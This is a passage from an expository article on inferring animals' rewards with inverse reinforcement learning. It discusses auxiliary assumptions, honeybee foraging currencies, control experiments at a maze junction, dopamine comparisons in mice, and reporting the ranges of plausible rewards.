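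In reward inference, exceptions should be common, because each combination of a reward and an auxiliary assumption usually predicts a different share of choices. For example, suppose H is the hypothesis that the far food is worth twice the near food (f = 2), the only alternative is f = 1, and the discount factor g is either 0.9 or 0.66. The researcher initially gives H a probability of 0.6. If g is 0.9, H predicts that the rat will choose the near food on 11% of trials, but the rat chooses it on 80 of 100. The probability of H falls to 0.17 if the researcher was 90% sure that g was 0.9, but rises to 0.65 if the researcher thought the two discount factors equally likely. It rises because the 80% fits f = 2 with g = 0.66 slightly better than it fits f = 1 with g = 0.9, and it fits f = 1 with g = 0.66 poorly.

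The rescue works only because 0.66 was among the alternatives. If the researcher's alternative to 0.9 had been 0.8, f = 2 would have predicted 48% near choices, and the recorded 80% would have counted heavily against it. According to Gershman, an auxiliary hypothesis protects a theory well only if it makes the awkward observation highly probable. General doubts about how rats discount are therefore not enough to rescue f = 2.

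An earlier Bayesian analysis by Jon Dorling (1979) also depended on such judgements. Dorling reconstructed how nineteenth-century astronomers responded to a discrepancy in the Moon's motion. They could blame Newton's theory or the assumption that tidal friction was negligible. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. After the discrepancy, Newton's theory remained at about 0.9, while the assumption fell to 0.003. The difference was this large partly because Dorling judged the discrepancy to be about 50 times more likely if tidal friction mattered than if it was negligible and Newton was wrong.

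Sober objects that when such numbers are only personal degrees of belief, the resulting division of blame "lacks normative force". Someone who starts with different numbers can blame the other assumption, and the calculation gives them no reason to change their mind. The objection is weaker if the numbers are based on public evidence. For instance, if separate tests had found discount factors near 0.66 in half of a large sample of similar rats, critics could check the 0.5 used above against that result.

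Researchers can also compare assumptions without giving them probabilities. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that each auxiliary hypothesis has its own degree of corroboration, based on the tests it has passed, and that scientists can use these degrees to guide their decisions. At the junction, the measured path lengths would be much better corroborated than a discount factor chosen for convenience.

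### Why honeybees return half full

In foraging theory, researchers have changed the assumed goal after a prediction failed. Behavioural ecologists were comparing animals' choices with the predictions of different goals, which they call currencies, before the term IRL existed. They commonly assumed that a forager maximises the net rate at which it brings energy home. But honeybees often leave flowers that still have nectar and return to the hive with their crops (the sacs in which they carry nectar) only partly full.

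Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston offered an explanation in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop* (1985). Carrying nectar makes flight more costly, so a bee that keeps collecting pays more for each further flower. They compared two currencies:

- rate: net energy gained per unit of time
- efficiency: net energy gained per unit of energy spent

The bees' loads, which were smaller when they had to fly longer between flowers, were consistent with maximising efficiency and inconsistent with maximising rate.

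An invented example shows how the two goals differ. A bee flies for 100 seconds to a patch, 50 seconds for each flower it visits there, and 100 seconds back. The nectar from each flower adds 1% to the energy the bee uses per second of flight, and supplies 500 times the energy that a bee with an empty crop uses in one second of flight. The crop holds nectar from 50 flowers.

| Load | Net gain per second | Net gain per unit of energy spent |
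|---|---|---|
| 28 flowers | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 flowers (full) | 8.0 | 6.4 |

A bee that maximises rate fills its crop, while one that maximises efficiency leaves after 28 flowers. If flights between flowers took 20 seconds instead of 50, the most efficient load would be 45 flowers. The differences within each column are only about 5%, so a small error in the energy a bee is assumed to use carrying nectar could change which goal appears to fit.

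A rival explanation keeps the goal of bringing home as much as possible but changes the constraint. Suppose the bee can spend only a fixed amount of energy on foraging before it dies. Each unit of energy it spends brings in 6.7 units with partial loads and 6.4 with full ones, so partial loads deliver more over its lifetime. If its time were limited instead, full loads would deliver more. Ronald Ydenberg, Clive Welham and colleagues developed this kind of explanation in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (1994). They assumed that animals gathering food for others maximise the total they deliver in a day. When the energy needed to feed themselves limits that total, the most efficient behaviour also delivers the most.

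Some evidence for an energy limit is independent of the crop-load data, as Sober's condition requires. Thomas Wolf and Schmid-Hempel attached small weights to worker bees and reported in 1989 that the extra load shortened their foraging lives. This suggests that flight effort uses up something a bee can't replace, so the original goal may have been right.

Other work complicates both explanations. In 1997, Moffatt and Núñez reported that a foraging bee's oxygen consumption depends on how quickly the food source supplies sugar, so a model in which only the load increases the energy used in foraging is incomplete. Núñez and Varjú had also suggested that bees return early to exchange information with the colony, which would be a benefit that neither currency includes.

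The 1994 paper proposed an experiment that could help distinguish an energy limit from a preference for efficiency. If foragers could feed themselves faster, the limit would matter less, and their behaviour should shift towards maximising rate. An animal that simply valued efficiency would have no reason to change.

### Experiments that cancel an assumption

The bee experiments depended on an accurate model of flight costs, but a researcher can sometimes avoid such a model by changing only the reward. At the junction, the researcher can reuse the food swap that revealed the rat's doubts. This means putting the near site's food at both sites for some trials and comparing the rat's choices with its usual ones.

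Let L₀ be the logarithm of the odds of going near when the foods are the same, and L₁ the logarithm when the far site has its usual food. Everything except the far food's value is the same in both conditions, so subtracting gives

L₁ − L₀ = b · p · g⁴ · (1 − f).

Since b, p and g are positive, the far food is worth less than the near food exactly when the rat chooses the near site more often with the usual food than with identical food. If it chooses the near site 80% of the time with the usual food and 77% with identical food, f is below 1, whatever the rat's discount factor, noise or doubts about the far site. A cost of running or a dislike of the exposed entrance also cancels out, because it affects both conditions equally.

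As before, the swap must not change the rat's opinion of the site or the noise in its choices, and the rat must know about the swap. The comparison also takes a lot of data. The researcher would need about 1,500 trials in each condition for the difference between 77% and 80% to be twice its standard error.

To estimate the size of f as well, the researcher needs values for b, p and g, which could come from other tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues used this approach to infer people's beliefs about a game. The main risk is that a parameter measured in one task may not apply in another. For example, monkeys' discount parameters from a standard test predicted their foraging poorly. Repeating the same junction with different known foods is therefore safer than using a discount factor from a different kind of test. If the subjects are people, the researcher can also ask them what they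 expect.

Researchers can also check a method on simulated agents whose reward they know. Ke and colleagues found that their method tolerated moderate errors in simulated data, even when they scrambled 30% of the states and actions used for fitting. Such a test shows that the method can handle noisy records, but not that it works when an auxiliary assumption is false.

### Dopamine as a check on inferred rewards

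Neural recordings offer evidence about reward that doesn't come from choices. Two of the studies discussed earlier used recordings from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023). Mice wandered around an empty arena while a depth camera filmed them and the researchers measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. A program divided the films into "syllables", such as grooming or sniffing.

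Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common syllables and inferred five reward functions, one for each hidden mode of behaviour. As examples of relatively high correlations with average dopamine, they report 0.40 and 0.48 for two of the modes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation of about 0.3 between average dopamine and the average of a single reward distribution for each pair of syllables. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, which is 16% and 23% for the two modes and about 9% for the single reward.

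The two correlations for separate modes were selected from five, so they don't show how well the method does overall. They also can't be compared directly with the 0.3, because the studies divided the behaviour differently.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also compares the full spread of inferred rewards with the spread of dopamine measurements. It uses a family of skewed distributions because earlier work had found that dopamine signals in rodents are skewed. The resemblance in shape therefore depends partly on what researchers already knew about dopamine. The default choice rule adds another assumption, that the agent judges a policy by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. The paper describes its result as a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, not a unique true one.

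Both comparisons assume that dopamine in this region represents reward. Some independent evidence supports a connection. Markowitz and colleagues found that triggering dopamine release when a mouse performed a chosen syllable could make it use that syllable more, and that a simulated agent given the measured dopamine as its reward made similar transitions between syllables. However, a signal that strengthens an action doesn't necessarily measure what the animal is trying to obtain.

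Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected. In the usual model, the error for a move from s to s′ is

r + g · V(s′) − V(s).

The prediction error is the reward with potential shaping added, where the potential of each state is its value. Behaviour can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, so it can't show whether dopamine represents reward or prediction error. But the correlation between dopamine and the inferred reward depends on which of the equivalent rewards the method selects.

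For an entropy-maximising agent, the average prediction error for an action, excluding the entropy bonus, is α · ln π(a | s). This is the trivial reward, which anyone can calculate by counting how often one syllable follows another. It would make a useful baseline, because if it correlated with dopamine as strongly as an inferred reward does, the inferred reward's correlation would not be evidence that it captures anything beyond those frequencies.

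In Ke and colleagues' analysis of these mice, letting the reward depend on the previous syllable made predictions worse, but the cause is uncertain. They attribute the result to how they prepared the data, because merging repeated syllables and dropping rare ones made the time between entries uneven. They also take it to suggest that the mice's behaviour has no long-term dependence on the past. If the data preparation caused the poor predictions, the result is weak evidence about the mice. Repeating the analysis with evenly spaced time steps would help to separate the two explanations.

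### Reporting every reward that remains plausible

After all these checks, a researcher will usually still be unsure about some assumptions. Economists who study *partial identification*, which Charles Manski did much to develop, recommend reporting every answer that the data and credible assumptions allow. Some IRL researchers have a similar aim. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Alberto Metelli, Giorgia Ramponi and colleagues study how to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward compatible with an expert's behaviour. That set normally allows for ambiguity in the reward under one choice rule and discount factor, so a scientist would also need to vary the auxiliary assumptions.

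In the junction example, suppose the researcher has reason to believe that each assumption lies within the range below. The last column gives the rewards that fit the 80% when only that assumption varies and the others stay at their baseline values.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Far food's value f |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity b | 4 to 8 | 0.84 to 1.11 |
| Discount factor g | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.10 |
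| Rat's confidence in the far site p | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Cost of each step | 0 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.14 |
| All four together | as above | 0.74 to 1.67 |

Varying one assumption at a time understates the uncertainty, because errors in several assumptions can add up. The full range rules out the far food being worthless or twice as good as the near food, but it doesn't show which food the rat prefers. Reporting only f = 0.95 would hide this uncertainty.

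The range depends on the limits the researcher sets, so those limits need the same independent support as any single value. If the researcher allowed every possible choice rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply and no reward would be ruled out. Limits that are too narrow could exclude the truth. But readers can see the limits and recalculate the range if they disagree with them.

When the reward has many parts, listing every compatible reward function may be impractical. The researcher can instead report which conclusions hold for all of them. For the agent that moved between places A and B, all the compatible functions led to the same prediction about its behaviour when a small treat was added at B, but they led to different predictions about its behaviour at the locked door.

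The range also shows that the most useful experiment would be the same-food control at the junction. Suppose the researcher runs it with enough trials to make sampling error negligible, and the rat goes near 77.2% of the time. The cost of each step then cancels, and f = 1 − 0.167 / (b · p · g⁴). For every combination of values in the table, f lies between 0.91 and 0.97, so the rat values the far food 3% to 9% less than the near food.
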